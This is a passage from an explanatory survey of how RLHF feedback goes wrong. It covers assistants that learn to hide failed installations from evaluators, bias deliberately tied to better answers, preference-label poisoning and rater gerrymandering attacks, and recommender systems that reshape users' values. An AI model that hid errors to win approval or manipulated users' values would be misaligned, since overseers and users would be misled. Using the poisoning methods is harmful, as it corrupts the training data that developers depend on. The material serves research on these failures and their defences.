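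If the log shows the drivers and then nothing, the assistant may have stopped there or may have hidden a failed installation. The evaluator's suspicion is the probability she gives to a hidden failure. If it is 50%, she values this log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 6), or −2. The table shows each policy's true average value, followed by her estimate of it.

| Policy | CUDA succeeds 50% of the time, suspicion 50% | CUDA succeeds 10% of the time, suspicion 90% |
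|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 / −2 | 1 / −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 / 3.5 | −2.5 / −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 / 4.5 | −3.4 / −2.9 |

In the first setting, the assistant should try CUDA and log any error. RLHF instead teaches it to hide errors, because the evaluator rates a hidden failure at −2 and a visible one at −4. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 1.5. Hiding errors scores better until the evaluator's suspicion exceeds 5/6.

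In the second setting, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. But the evaluator is so suspicious of a silent log that RLHF teaches the assistant to attempt another installation that will probably fail, to show that it has nothing to hide, which is overjustification. Making evaluators more suspicious therefore prevents one failure but risks causing the other.

The evaluator makes these mistakes because she does not adjust her suspicion to what the assistant has learned to do. Lang and colleagues show that if she knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly, her estimates would be right on average, so a policy that looked good to her would be good. Nobody knows a large language model's policy that exactly, and training keeps changing it.

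### Inferring values through what the evaluator believed

The remedy, as with the robot hand that seemed to have grasped a ball, is to treat each judgment as a judgment of what the evaluator thought had happened. The learner does this by using the formula that includes B to infer her values.

Even if the learner knows B exactly and has unlimited comparisons, it may not be able to recover G. Let D(s) be the difference between two candidate value functions. The evaluator would make the same choices under both if

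Σₛ B(s | o) D(s) = 0 for every observation o.

Lang and colleagues prove that comparisons determine the true values, up to an added constant that never matters, only if no nonzero D satisfies this condition. They consider only differences D that rewards for individual states could produce, and they call the set of those that satisfy the condition the ambiguity.

The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors. Suppose the evaluator considers both cases equally likely. Success is truly worth 11 in total in either case, but her choices depend only on the average of the two values. She would make the same choices if success were worth −9 without suppression and 31 with it. If the installation had a 50% chance of success, a learner that settled on those values would estimate that suppressing errors was worth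 13 and logging them −6.5. More comparisons would not correct this, because none of them depends on the difference between the two values.

The remedy works in a second example. The assistant has installed Python and can now try to install NumPy, another package, with an even chance of success. Stopping is worth 0, a quiet success 5, and a failure −1. The assistant can also produce a long log to prove that it succeeded, but the user dislikes long logs, so a success with one is worth only 4. On average, installing quietly is therefore worth 2, and installing with the long log is worth 1.5.

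A quiet success leaves the same log as stopping. If the evaluator thinks there is only a 10% chance that this log means success, she values it at 0.5. Standard RLHF treats 0.5 as the value of a quiet success and trains the assistant to produce the long log instead. An algorithm with a correct model of her belief can infer from other logs that stopping is worth 0, because rewards add up over the steps. It can then divide 0.5 by 0.1 to get the true value of a quiet success, which is 5, so the assistant installs quietly.

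Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators in four settings, two for each example. Standard RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four, and the learner that modelled the evaluator's beliefs chose the right one in three. In the CUDA setting with 50% suspicion, it still chose a policy that hid errors. They attribute its success in the other CUDA setting to luck, because the ambiguity remained.

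### When the belief model is wrong

If there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred values. But the multiplier can be large when the evaluator's judgments barely reflect the value being inferred.

In the NumPy example, misjudging the evaluator's belief by five percentage points is harmful only when she almost never interprets the log as a success. If she gives success a 10% chance but the learner assumes 15%, the learner infers that a quiet success is worth 0.5 / 0.15, or about 3.3. Installing quietly then appears to be worth about 1.2, less than 1.5, and the assistant goes back to producing the long log. If she gives success a 90% chance and the learner assumes 95%, the learner infers a value of about 4.7 and still chooses correctly.

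The guarantee covers only small errors. Lang and colleagues also assume that what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, not directly on what the AI tells her. They mention an AI that manages someone's savings and falsely assures him that the savings are growing, but they don't analyze this case. The models that Wen and colleagues trained were closer to this case, because what evaluators read included the models' arguments.

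*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives some evidence on how accurate a model of a changing person has to be. It considers people who are still learning how a task works while an AI infers their goals from their actions. Nobody is misleading these people, but their actions reflect mistaken beliefs as well as values.

In one experiment, simulated learners moved around a small grid, and the AI had to determine which of 25 reward functions they were pursuing. When it wrongly assumed their behaviour was fixed, it gave the true function a probability barely above the initial 4%, even after 181 attempts at the task. It did much better when it knew they were learning, and usually did not need to know exactly how.

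People's behaviour while they are learning can even reveal values that their settled behaviour would not. Giles and Chan describe a person who picks one of two actions and gets an apple or a banana at random. If she knows that her choice makes no difference, the AI cannot tell from it which fruit she prefers. If she is still learning, she will tend to repeat an action that gave her the fruit she wanted and abandon one that did not. The AI can infer her preference from this mistake, but only if it knows that she is making it.

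### Modelling features instead of whole events

People do not assign probabilities to every possible sequence of computer states, so nobody could write down B for a real evaluator. In the 2025 successor to this work, Lang and Forré suppose instead that the evaluator judges a few features. The true value of a behaviour is the sum of its feature strengths, each multiplied by how much she cares about that feature. Her rating is the same sum, calculated with the feature strengths she believes are present.

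The learner can recover the values if every combination of features that could really occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator believed she saw. She has to recognize each kind of problem at least some of the time, but she can be wrong about some examples.

In one example, an evaluator rates computer code without noticing that it contains a security vulnerability. Her ratings are compatible with any attitude toward vulnerabilities, so a learner could conclude that she likes them. Adding one program whose vulnerability she does notice solves the problem, even if she still misses the first one.

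Suppose that working code is worth 1 to her and a vulnerability lowers its value by 10. She rates the program whose flaw she misses 1 and the one whose flaw she sees −9. A learner with an accurate record of what she noticed will infer the full penalty of 10 and score both programs at −9, correcting her first rating. If the learner is instead designed on the assumption that she noticed both flaws, it has to fit different ratings for two equally flawed programs, and a least-squares fit will put the penalty at 5.

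The learner doesn't need to know the evaluator's exact features either. Lang and Forré say that one belief model "covers" another if it can represent every combination of true values and ratings that the other can. If a covering model leaves no ambiguity, the learner can use it in place of the evaluator's true model. A more flexible model is more likely to cover the evaluator's but may leave more ambiguity. In their example of a robot hand and a button on a small grid, a model that allowed mirror-image positions to have different values left the values undetermined. Requiring mirror images to have equal value removed the ambiguity.

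They suggest building a covering model from a large language model, whose internal activity seems to represent many human concepts in a form that a weighted sum can extract. One version would represent what happened, and a second what the evaluator understood. Engineers would fit the value weights to her ratings using the second version, then apply them to the first.

Lang and Forré have not tested this, and they call the second version, which must miss the same things as the evaluator, the most speculative part. They suggest creating it by instructing the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using a less capable copy from earlier in training. An instruction might change what the model writes without changing its internal representation of the facts. An earlier copy might miss different things than a person would.

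A simpler version applies when the evaluator lacks information that she would understand if she had it. Engineers can train the reward model on only what she saw, such as the log, and later apply it to the full record. This prevents the reward model from connecting her approval to events she didn't know about.

### Giving evaluators better information

A developer can also try to correct the evaluator's belief before she judges, which leaves less for the learner to model. In *RLHS* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group as *Machine Bullshit*, evaluators rate advice after seeing a simulation of its consequences. A shopper would learn that the phone lacked 5G before rating the assistant that recommended it. In simulations of three kinds of consultation and in experiments with people, training on these ratings served users' actual interests better than training on immediate ratings, and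 satisfaction stayed high. The method depends on the simulation being accurate, and a single simulated outcome may not capture effects that unfold over many stages.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured "false trust", the share of the answers people judged correct that were actually wrong. Explanations that gave only an answer's strengths led to a very high rate of false trust, while those that gave both strengths and weaknesses led to the lowest rate. The models in the question-answering experiment by Wen and colleagues argued only for their own answers, so asking for the weaknesses as well might have helped the evaluators. But if the same model writes both sides and its reward still depends on approval, training could teach it to mention only the weaknesses that evaluators don't mind.

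## Preference datasets: swapped choices, bundled biases and selected raters

A rater can understand exactly what she is judging and still produce misleading data. A preference dataset usually contains the prompt, the two answers and a label for the preferred one. It seldom records why she preferred that answer, what condition she was in, or why the collector chose her to judge that pair. Three experiments from 2026 examine what can go wrong between a rater's judgment and what a reward model learns from it.

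### Raters who defend the answer they rejected

In experiments on "choice blindness", people chose between two faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. People missed 87% of the swaps and gave reasons for choices they had never made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with people doing RLHF work.

Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. After half of the choices, they saw a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked for a reason. Four times per person, it was the answer they had rejected. The workers missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91%, 95% confidence interval 86% to 94%).

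One participant had chosen an answer that explained Lucifer's name through the planet Venus. The page showed the other answer in its place, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. In 21% of all swaps, the participant's explanation drew on the substituted answer. In another 34.5%, it matched the original choice, so these participants seem to have kept their preference even though they didn't object to the swap. Most of the remaining explanations were too vague to trace to either answer.

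The swap came after the software had recorded the choice, so it put no wrong labels into any dataset. The experiment shows a weakness in one possible safeguard, because showing raters their supposed choices would probably not reveal that someone had altered the labels. It does not measure how often labels are wrong. The page also hid the other answer, whereas professional rating platforms often keep both visible.

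But labels do sometimes go wrong after collection. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, another widely used dataset. People found it only by manual inspection, months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

Wu also tested fifteen language models as replacements for human raters. After each model chose an answer, the next message calmly stated that it had chosen the other one. Nine models almost always objected, but the other six accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of cases. Another version of the message described the choice correctly, called the other answer much better and asked the model to reconsider. The thirteen models with valid data then switched answers at a median rate of 91%.

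Some of the models seem to have noticed the false claim only by comparing it with their own written reasons. When Wu had them state a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of false claims, up from 1.5%, while six models still objected almost every time. A pipeline that takes one verdict from an AI judge, with no arguments afterward, would avoid both problems.

### How many wrong labels a reward model absorbs

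Wu flipped some of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the result. In a model with 86 million parameters, flipping 16% of the labels at random halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers. In a model with 2 billion parameters, halving the gap took 33%. The usual quality measure, the share of held-out pairs that the model ranks correctly, fell only slightly. In the smaller model, it dropped by 0.9 points with 10% of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

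Accuracy stays high because random flips, like random misclicks, narrow the gap between two answers but usually leave their order unchanged. If raters prefer answer A with probability p, and a share ε of the labels gets flipped at random, the share of labels that favour A is

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

If p is 0.7 and ε is 0.2, then q is 0.62, and the fitted score gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49. A learner that knows ε can recover p with the formula p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε), unless ε is one half, in which case the labels contain no information.

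Wu also had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each prompt, and scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. With half the labels flipped, the picks scored no better than random ones, as expected from pure noise. But the corrupted model's own scores for its picks rose steadily with the number of answers available, so a developer watching those scores would have seen what looked like progress.

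Flipping labels did the most damage on pairs with close scores. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model reversed its ranking of 40% of the test pairs, compared with 23% when the flipped 30% had the largest gaps. Flipping half of all labels at random reversed only slightly more, 44%.

Wu's explanation is that the reward model learns disproportionately from close calls. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a correctly labelled pair shifts the scores with a strength of 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.50 for a score gap of 0 but only 0.05 for a gap of 3. The model therefore soon learns little more from obvious pairs but continues to learn from close calls. Flipping all the close calls also leaves no correctly labelled ones to counteract them. This may not be the whole explanation, because a flipped obvious pair with a gap of 3 shifts the scores in the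 wrong direction with a strength of 0.95. Presumably the many obvious pairs that are still correctly labelled outweigh it.

Errors are also most likely in close calls. Wu's AI judges accepted false claims more often when their first preference was weak. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses labels indicating which of two preferences is stronger, and simulates more errors when the two preferences are similar in strength. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a correction that estimates a separate ε for each pair, based on its content and how the two answers relate.

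All the flips in Wu's training runs were artificial, and nobody has shown that a sixth of the labels in a real dataset are wrong in this way. But the dataset was already noisy before the flips, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with its raters only about 63% of the time.

### Judgments that depend on the wording or the day

A label can accurately record a rater's choice even if the rater would have chosen differently on another day. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such cases in PRISM, where some people had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once. One person gave the same chatbot reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

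Among 44 repeated ratings that differed by at least 15 points, the researchers attributed 57% to raters having no real opinion, 32% to preferences constructed on the spot from whatever stood out, and 9% to mistakes in doing the task. They judged the remaining case to be a genuine but unsettled preference. They recommend discarding or down-weighting answers with no opinion behind them, improving the questions that produce constructed preferences, and fixing the task where people misunderstood it. Adding parameters to a noise model would not separate these causes. The classification rests on the researchers' reading of a small number of cases.

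In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one rater scored a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Filtering for consistency would therefore also select stricter raters. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

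Raters' working conditions might also shift their judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to favour replies that offer immediate emotional validation. If 20% of labels come from raters under strain, and the strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating reply, support for that reply rises from 50% to 53%. The reward model then gives it an extra 0.12 points. Under the earlier formula for flattery, training with c = 10 would multiply the odds of the validating reply by 3.3.

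Hiring more raters under the same conditions would leave the 3-point shift in place. No direct evidence yet shows that such a shift occurs in RLHF. The argument that it does is based on reports of psychological strain among content moderators, who often work for the same kinds of contractor. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking whether raters' preferences drift during a session or after a run of disturbing prompts. Developers would need to keep timestamps and rater identities to do this.

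### A bias bundled with better answers

Even raters who judge well under good conditions can teach a model something they do not want. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, point out that raters usually compare answers written by the model in training, and that a label records which answer is better but not why. If the model's better answers also carry some bias, honest labels will favour the bias. The learning system itself causes this problem, without affecting the raters' reasoning.

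The researchers built such a model from Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. When a prompt contained the words "can you", about half of the model's answers were helpful and safe but repeatedly mentioned "AI", while the rest were poor or harmful and didn't mention it. GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers then paired the best and worst answers to each prompt for training.

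In 41.21% of the pairs, the preferred answer had the bias and the rejected one did not. The reverse was true in 0.12%. In the remaining pairs, both answers had the bias or neither did, so those labels gave no direct evidence about it.

A reward model trained on these pairs learned to reward the bias itself. On 1,000 new pairs with similar content, in which only one version mentioned "AI", it scored that version higher 76.9% of the time. GPT-4.1, which had supplied the labels, showed the opposite preference and chose the version without the bias in 79.4% of similar tests.

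Training the policy then raised the share of answers with the bias from 19% to nearly 100%, both with a separate reward model and with direct preference optimization. The answers also improved overall.

A small example shows why the labels could not stop the bias from growing. Suppose raters value quality at 2 points and the bias at 0. If the two always appear together, the comparisons show only that the combination is worth 2 points, so a reward model that gives 1 point to each fits the labels as well as one that gives both points to quality. Only comparisons that separate the two, such as a good answer with the bias against an equally good one without it, can show which model is right.

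Hahm and colleagues confirmed that this link matters by varying its strength. When biased answers were only slightly better than the others, picking the best of 16 answers still raised their share from 11% to 33%. When biased and unbiased answers were about equally good, the bias did not grow. Picking the best answer amplified not only the word "AI" but also sexist, populist and militarist propaganda, promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike, and talk of self-preservation.

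To check that the pattern did not depend on an AI judge, the researchers had 20 people pick the best and worst answers to 1,000 prompts. People preferred a biased answer over an unbiased one in 36.05% of the 993 usable cases, and did the reverse in 1.31%.

The remedies fell short, mostly because they reduced the bias by giving up quality:

- **Collecting new labels after each round.** By the fifth round the bias grew much more slowly, but so did the quality of the answers. Most new pairs contained two biased answers, so they no longer rewarded the bias, but they did not show the model a good answer without it.
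- **Reward models designed to resist misleading features.** Two of the three designs held the bias to 59% and 67% of answers. Their answers beat the original model's only 64% and 70% of the time, whereas the third design exceeded 90% but let the bias reach 100%.
- **Reward models trained elsewhere.** Four outside models preferred answers without "AI" when the content was otherwise similar. Picking the best answer with them still increased the bias, because this model's biased answers really were better.
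- **A detector.** It looked for two distinct clusters of answers to the same prompt, one with higher rewards. It often picked up the trigger phrase, but had a false positive rate of 56%.

The researchers deliberately trained the model to link quality with bias. Whether such a link arises in ordinary training is an open question, but an attacker with access to the starting model's training data could plant one. The attack might not take many examples, since the bias grew about as much when biased pairs made up 5% of an otherwise ordinary dataset as it did with the fully tampered data.

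### Choosing who judges what

Someone collecting preference data can steer a reward model by choosing who rates which response, without changing the responses or the labels. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) describe two raters, Alice and Bob, who each have time to judge the safety of one chatbot response. One response is about health and the other about politics. Past judgments suggest that Alice is the stricter of the two about health, and Bob about politics.

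Suppose Alice calls health responses unsafe 80% of the time and political ones 30% of the time, and Bob's rates are the reverse. Their average rate is 55% on each topic. If Alice judges politics and Bob judges health, each response has a 30% chance of being labeled "unsafe". If they swap topics, the chance rises to 80%. Under either assignment, both people answer truthfully and do the same amount of work, and each response gets one judgment, so an audit that counts participation would find no difference.

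The collector can change the expected number of "unsafe" labels by swapping raters' tasks only if the raters' strictness varies with the subject. If Alice labeled responses unsafe 80% of the time on every subject and Bob 30%, swapping their tasks would change which response got the stricter rater but not the expected total.

Liu, Guo and Conitzer tested this with existing datasets in which people had judged many of the same items. A simulated collector used people's past judgments to decide who would judge each new item, without seeing the new judgments. In the text experiments, the collector also had to preserve the demographic make-up of each item's panel. They then trained a model on the selected judgments and compared it with models trained on judgments from people assigned without regard to their past judgments. The table shows the change in the share of new items that the model flagged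 as unsafe or highly hazardous.

| Data and aim | Change in items flagged (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety, first split, more flags | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| Chatbot safety, second split, more flags | +5.0 | 0.1 to 12.7 |
| Larger safety dataset, 3 judgments per person, more flags | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| Larger safety dataset, 9 judgments per person, more flags | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |
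| Road videos, more flags | +12.5 | 8.6 to 16.9 |
| Road videos, fewer flags | −9.5 | −13.7 to −6.0 |

The size of the effect varied greatly, even between two ways of dividing the same safety dataset. The result with nine judgments per person is especially uncertain. The estimate was −5.5 points against the first two neutral assignments the researchers tried, and became positive only when they used six others. Two neutral assignments can produce noticeably different models when each item gets only three judgments.

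The video results are stronger evidence, because the collector could steer the model in either direction. The average hazard scores of the models steered up and down differed by 7.0 points out of 100. This difference disappeared when the researchers shuffled each person's judgments among the past videos, so the collector's influence came from knowing what each person was strict about.

Fixing half of the assignments by a rule that ignored judgments reduced the difference from 7.0 points to 2.8, with the same number of judgments from each person. Requiring everyone to judge a set number of videos from each of several content groups helped less, and a similar rule did not reliably help with text. These quotas work only if the groups match the subjects people disagree about.

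Reassigning people can change majorities with almost as few changes as falsifying answers. In 120 test problems, the researchers compared how many people they would have to reassign with how many answers they would have to falsify to get the same majorities. Reassignment could not produce those majorities in 29 cases. Where a change was needed and possible, reassignment took between one and two new assignments for each answer that would have to be falsified. These calculations assumed that the collector already knew the current answers, but the simulated collector did not know them.

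### Forged labels

Preference poisoning is the more familiar attack, in which someone falsifies labels. An outsider might create fake accounts, bribe raters or infect their devices. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied attackers who flip a limited number of labels to make a reward model favour or reject a chosen target, such as a product or a harmful reply.

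In a test on the safety of a language model, flipping 0.3% of the labels gave the attack a success rate of nearly 100%. In a product recommendation task, flipping 1% gave a success rate of 60% to 70%, and flipping 5% gave 100%. Overall accuracy hardly changed in either case. In the *Aligning to Illusions* experiment, random flips had to reach a sixth of the labels to halve the signal. A targeted attack can succeed with fewer flips because it only has to change how the model rates one thing. One simple and often effective method was to flip the comparisons that most resembled the target.

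None of the tested defences worked consistently. Removing unusual data or the labels that fit worst had little effect in most tests, and no defence made a significant difference on the language model. This is partly because a forged preference looks like an honest but unusual opinion.

The researchers suggest spreading the data across many raters, so that each labels a small share, and taking a majority vote on every pair. The safety dataset they used contained about 330,000 question-and-answer pairs from 70 raters, so four dishonest raters could have corrupted nearly 6% of it.

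Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose a defence that does not require identifying the forged labels. In the simplified models they analyse, flipping a label changes that pair's effect on training by a fixed amount, which depends on how much the two answers differ in the features the model uses. A developer can calculate this amount before training and remove the K pairs that could do the most damage, where K is the largest number of labels an attacker might have flipped. A milder version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

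This protection has a drawback when nobody has attacked, because it discards or weakens honest judgments. It works best when the attacker has concentrated on the most influential pairs. The protection also targets pairs whose answers differ greatly, while the damage in the label-corruption runs was greatest in close calls. These findings are compatible because two answers can differ greatly and still be equally good.

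### Which correction fits which fault

A label that favours answer A over answer B may record a rater's judgment that was changed, made for a hidden reason or selectively collected, or someone may have forged the label. These cases look the same in the dataset but need different corrections.

| Fault | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Changed judgment | Strain makes a rater favour validating replies | Record the conditions, include them in the likelihood, and ask again under different conditions |
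| Hidden reason | A rater picks the better answer, which also promotes a brand | Compare answers that differ only in the suspected bias, or ask which features the rater valued |
| Selective collection | The collector gives health responses to the person strictest about health | Assign raters by a rule that ignores their past judgments, and log every assignment |
| Forged label | An attacker submits a false preference | Verify the source, limit each rater's share, and get independent judgments of the same pair |

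A majority vote protects against a few raters who falsify their choices, but it can amplify a bias that comes bundled with the better answer. If each honest rater has a 70% chance of choosing that answer, a majority of three independent raters will choose it 78% of the time. Voting also doesn't help when whoever collects the data has handpicked the raters.

Randomly assigning items to people protects against a collector who selects which people judge which items. If the collector also records each person's chance of receiving each item, the learner can give more weight to the kinds of people who are underrepresented in the data. It cannot do this for people who had no chance of being asked.

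Someone has to suspect a bias before they can design comparisons to expose it as the hidden reason for a rater's choice. Asking the same rater to judge the pair again would not reveal the bias, because she would honestly make the same choice. A second judgment can expose a forged label or a passing state of mind, but the rater should not be told what she supposedly chose before. Most participants in the swap experiment would have left a false record uncorrected.

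## When a message changes the values themselves

A message can change what a person cares about. Her later judgment then accurately reflects her new values, and a learner that discounts it as induced, assuming her values are unchanged, will keep serving values she no longer holds. It is hard for an observer to tell whether a message changed her values or only distorted her judgment. Asking her again later helps a little, since most of the opinion shifts in the persuasion trials faded within months. But a shift that lasts could be either a new value or an uncorrected false belief.

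Many methods avoid the question by treating values as fixed, as Christiano's model did with the considered judgment X. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) criticizes research that makes this assumption and argues for treating values as developing over the long term.

### Values that work only on familiar ground

Dai had raised the danger in December 2018, in a short post on the forum LessWrong now filed under *Human-AI Safety*. He compared people to image classifiers, which can do well on ordinary photographs but fail on inputs unlike their training data, or on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool them. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be sturdier. He had previously supposed that people had something like software bugs, which cause trouble in rare cases. The comparison led him to suspect that people judge sensibly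 only in a small, hard-to-define range of situations, and badly outside it.

If so, a well-meaning AI could corrupt people's values by accident. It might give them power, or put them in new situations, faster than their moral thinking could adapt. It might offer pleasures that part of their motivation cannot resist, such as far stronger versions of today's video games. If a person asked the AI to help her find out what she most wants, it would look for whatever she rates highest. That would in effect be a search for adversarial examples against her values, and the AI might find a moral argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai granted that new technology would cause some of these problems without AI, but he expected AI to speed up technology more than moral thinking. He also expected hostile outsiders to use their own AIs to change people's values deliberately.

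Some evidence for the comparison comes from perception. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker reported that subtle image changes designed to fool several computer vision systems also biased what people saw. The bias was 2 to 3% for a small change and grew with larger ones. This effect is modest, and misperceiving a picture is very different from adopting new moral values.

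### Can values be wrong about themselves?

One reader of Dai's post doubted that the comparison made sense. The reader argued that a classifier that calls a truck an ostrich is wrong because the picture shows a truck, but that a person's values have no such outside standard, because they are the standard for an AI that serves her. Dai replied that he had no formal account, but that it seemed wrong to treat essentially random reactions to alien situations as someone's real values and then maximize them. He thought some values were plainly more arbitrary than others, and that a value a person learned in childhood about familiar things, or one with a deep philosophical justification, had a better claim to be real than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting her brain.

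The reader then suggested that a person facing two wholly alien situations would be indifferent between them, and that anyone who talked her into a preference would be changing her beliefs, not her values. Dai partly accepted this. He said that people's values apply to their mental models of the world, and that in a strange enough situation they cannot build a model at all. But an attacker can also target the model-building. He suggested that many ineffective charities do this by exploiting the part of the mind that estimates how much good a donation does.

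Another reader argued that if people can never identify the situations in which their values fail, the problem is hopeless, and if they can, their full values are already immune. This overlooks failures that people can recognize afterwards, or with help, but not at the moment of choice. For example, someone who joined a cult at twenty may not see what it did to her until she is forty.

On Dai's view, a value learner should treat people's judgments about very unfamiliar situations as weak evidence, even when those people are sincere and nobody has manipulated them.

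A researcher in the discussion thought explicit reasoning would offer some protection, because even if quick moral intuitions might be badly wrong in unfamiliar conditions, people can reason step by step and notice when they don't understand a situation well enough to judge it. Dai answered that explicit reasoning is often wrong in the short and medium run, and that it might eventually reach the right answer only for the few people who are especially good at it. He agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can err in the same direction, as when someone wants a conclusion to be true, or one can overrule the other. He cited Nazism and cults as cases where human manipulators had already defeated this check, and doubted that it would stop an AI searching much harder for ways around it.

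The researcher mostly agreed, with a reservation that seems fair. Human reasoning has worked in environments very different from the ones in which people evolved, whereas classifiers fail on images barely different from their training data. A reader of another of Dai's posts trusted instinct more than reasoning. This reader wrote that if a grand theory of society calls for killing a whole class of people, the gut feeling that killing them is wrong is the safety mechanism.

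### Certainty as a defence

One reader asked why an AI wouldn't simply be careful, since an AI that shares its user's values should also share her wish not to have them corrupted. Dai answered that other people might not worry about corruption, and then their AIs wouldn't either. Even a careful AI would face questions about its user's values that it could not answer alone and could not ask her without risking corrupting them. If it was too cautious, it would be paralysed or settle for poor choices that seemed safe, and if it was not cautious enough, it would corrupt her values despite its efforts.

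People who are certain of their values can protect them more easily. They don't think they need further moral development, so they can tell their AIs to block every outside message that might change their minds. Dai wanted to go on learning from other people, so he could not do the same without giving up his own moral development. He admitted that he might be willing to manipulate people whose values he thought very likely wrong, such as those who cared only about the glory of their god, especially if they were trying to manipulate him. But those people could block his messages.

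Another reader thought this was part of a broader problem, since competing AIs can do harm even if each serves its owner faithfully. The reader asked why the corruption of values deserved special attention. Dai replied that AIs might settle other conflicts by agreeing to merge. But the terms of a merger would reflect each side's power beforehand, and a contest of manipulation would already have favoured people with simple, certain values.

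### A model in which the judge can change

Carroll and colleagues give the problem a mathematical form. The usual model of an agent acting over time, a Markov decision process, has states s, actions a, probabilities for the next state, and one reward function. Their Dynamic Reward version also keeps track of the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates events: her preferences, beliefs, emotions and so on. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′). The AI's action influences both the next state of the world and the next state of the person:

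P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each version of the person can therefore score the same event differently. A designer has to choose an objective, U, that turns the whole history of events and cognitive states into a single number. Carroll and colleagues call the situation "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by the standards of every version the person could become.

Carroll and colleagues define θ broadly, so it changes both when a person acquires a false belief and when she changes her mind about what matters. They accept this because existing methods of learning rewards cannot reliably separate preferences from everything else that affects a judgment.

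### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system repeatedly chooses whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Suppose it chooses once a day. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist by the next day, and if it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. The scores Bob gives a single day depend on whether he judges it as a conspiracy theorist or in his natural state.

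| Who judges | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob would not want to see the theories even if he came to believe them, while influenced Bob would want to see them even if he stopped believing them. The next table gives ten-day totals, starting with natural Bob, under four of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

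| Whose values judge each day | Total for doing nothing | Total for showing theories daily |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is that day (present values) | 100 | 800 |
| Bob as he was at the start (initial values) | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is after the last day (final values) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Bob as he would have been without the system (uninfluenced values) | 100 | −1,000 |

Judging by present values rewards the system for converting Bob. The first day lowers the total reward by 100, but each of the other nine adds 100. Recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time resemble this objective, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Judging by final values strengthens the incentive, because the converted Bob also approves of the day that converted him. Even if the system runs for only one day, converting him then yields a reward of 100, compared with 10 for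 not converting him. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF for language models comes closest to the final-values objective, because raters judge a reply after it has affected them.

The total of 800 treats a point for natural Bob as worth the same as a point for influenced Bob. Philosophers dispute this, so the total doesn't establish that Bob really is better off as a conspiracy theorist, as a defender of present values might claim. Natural Bob could also exaggerate his dislike to protect himself, and influenced Bob could exaggerate in return. Even a much stronger honest dislike would only delay the day from which converting him gives a higher total than leaving him alone. With the original numbers, that is the third day. If natural Bob scored the theories at −1,000 instead of −100, it would be the thirteenth. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with one possible,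 irreversible change. If the person's average reward after the change would be higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

Planning only a day or two ahead would keep this system from converting Bob, but it isn't a general solution. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses users' trust only later, which is partly why YouTube explored longer planning. However, planning further ahead could let a recommender learn that addicting its users increases its reward.

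### Earlier values and their limits

Optimizing for Bob's initial values protects him if he starts out as natural Bob. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, though, the system will keep showing him theories, and if he somehow recovers, it will convert him again against his current wishes. Optimizing for his uninfluenced values, the ones he would have had without the system, works better here. He would have recovered after a day on his own, so the system shows him one more day of theories, then follows natural Bob's values and stops. This is close to the counterfactual remedy for the child and its parents, and like that remedy it does not correct for other people's influence on him. It also gives the AI no reason to help a person develop further than she would have alone, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapist.

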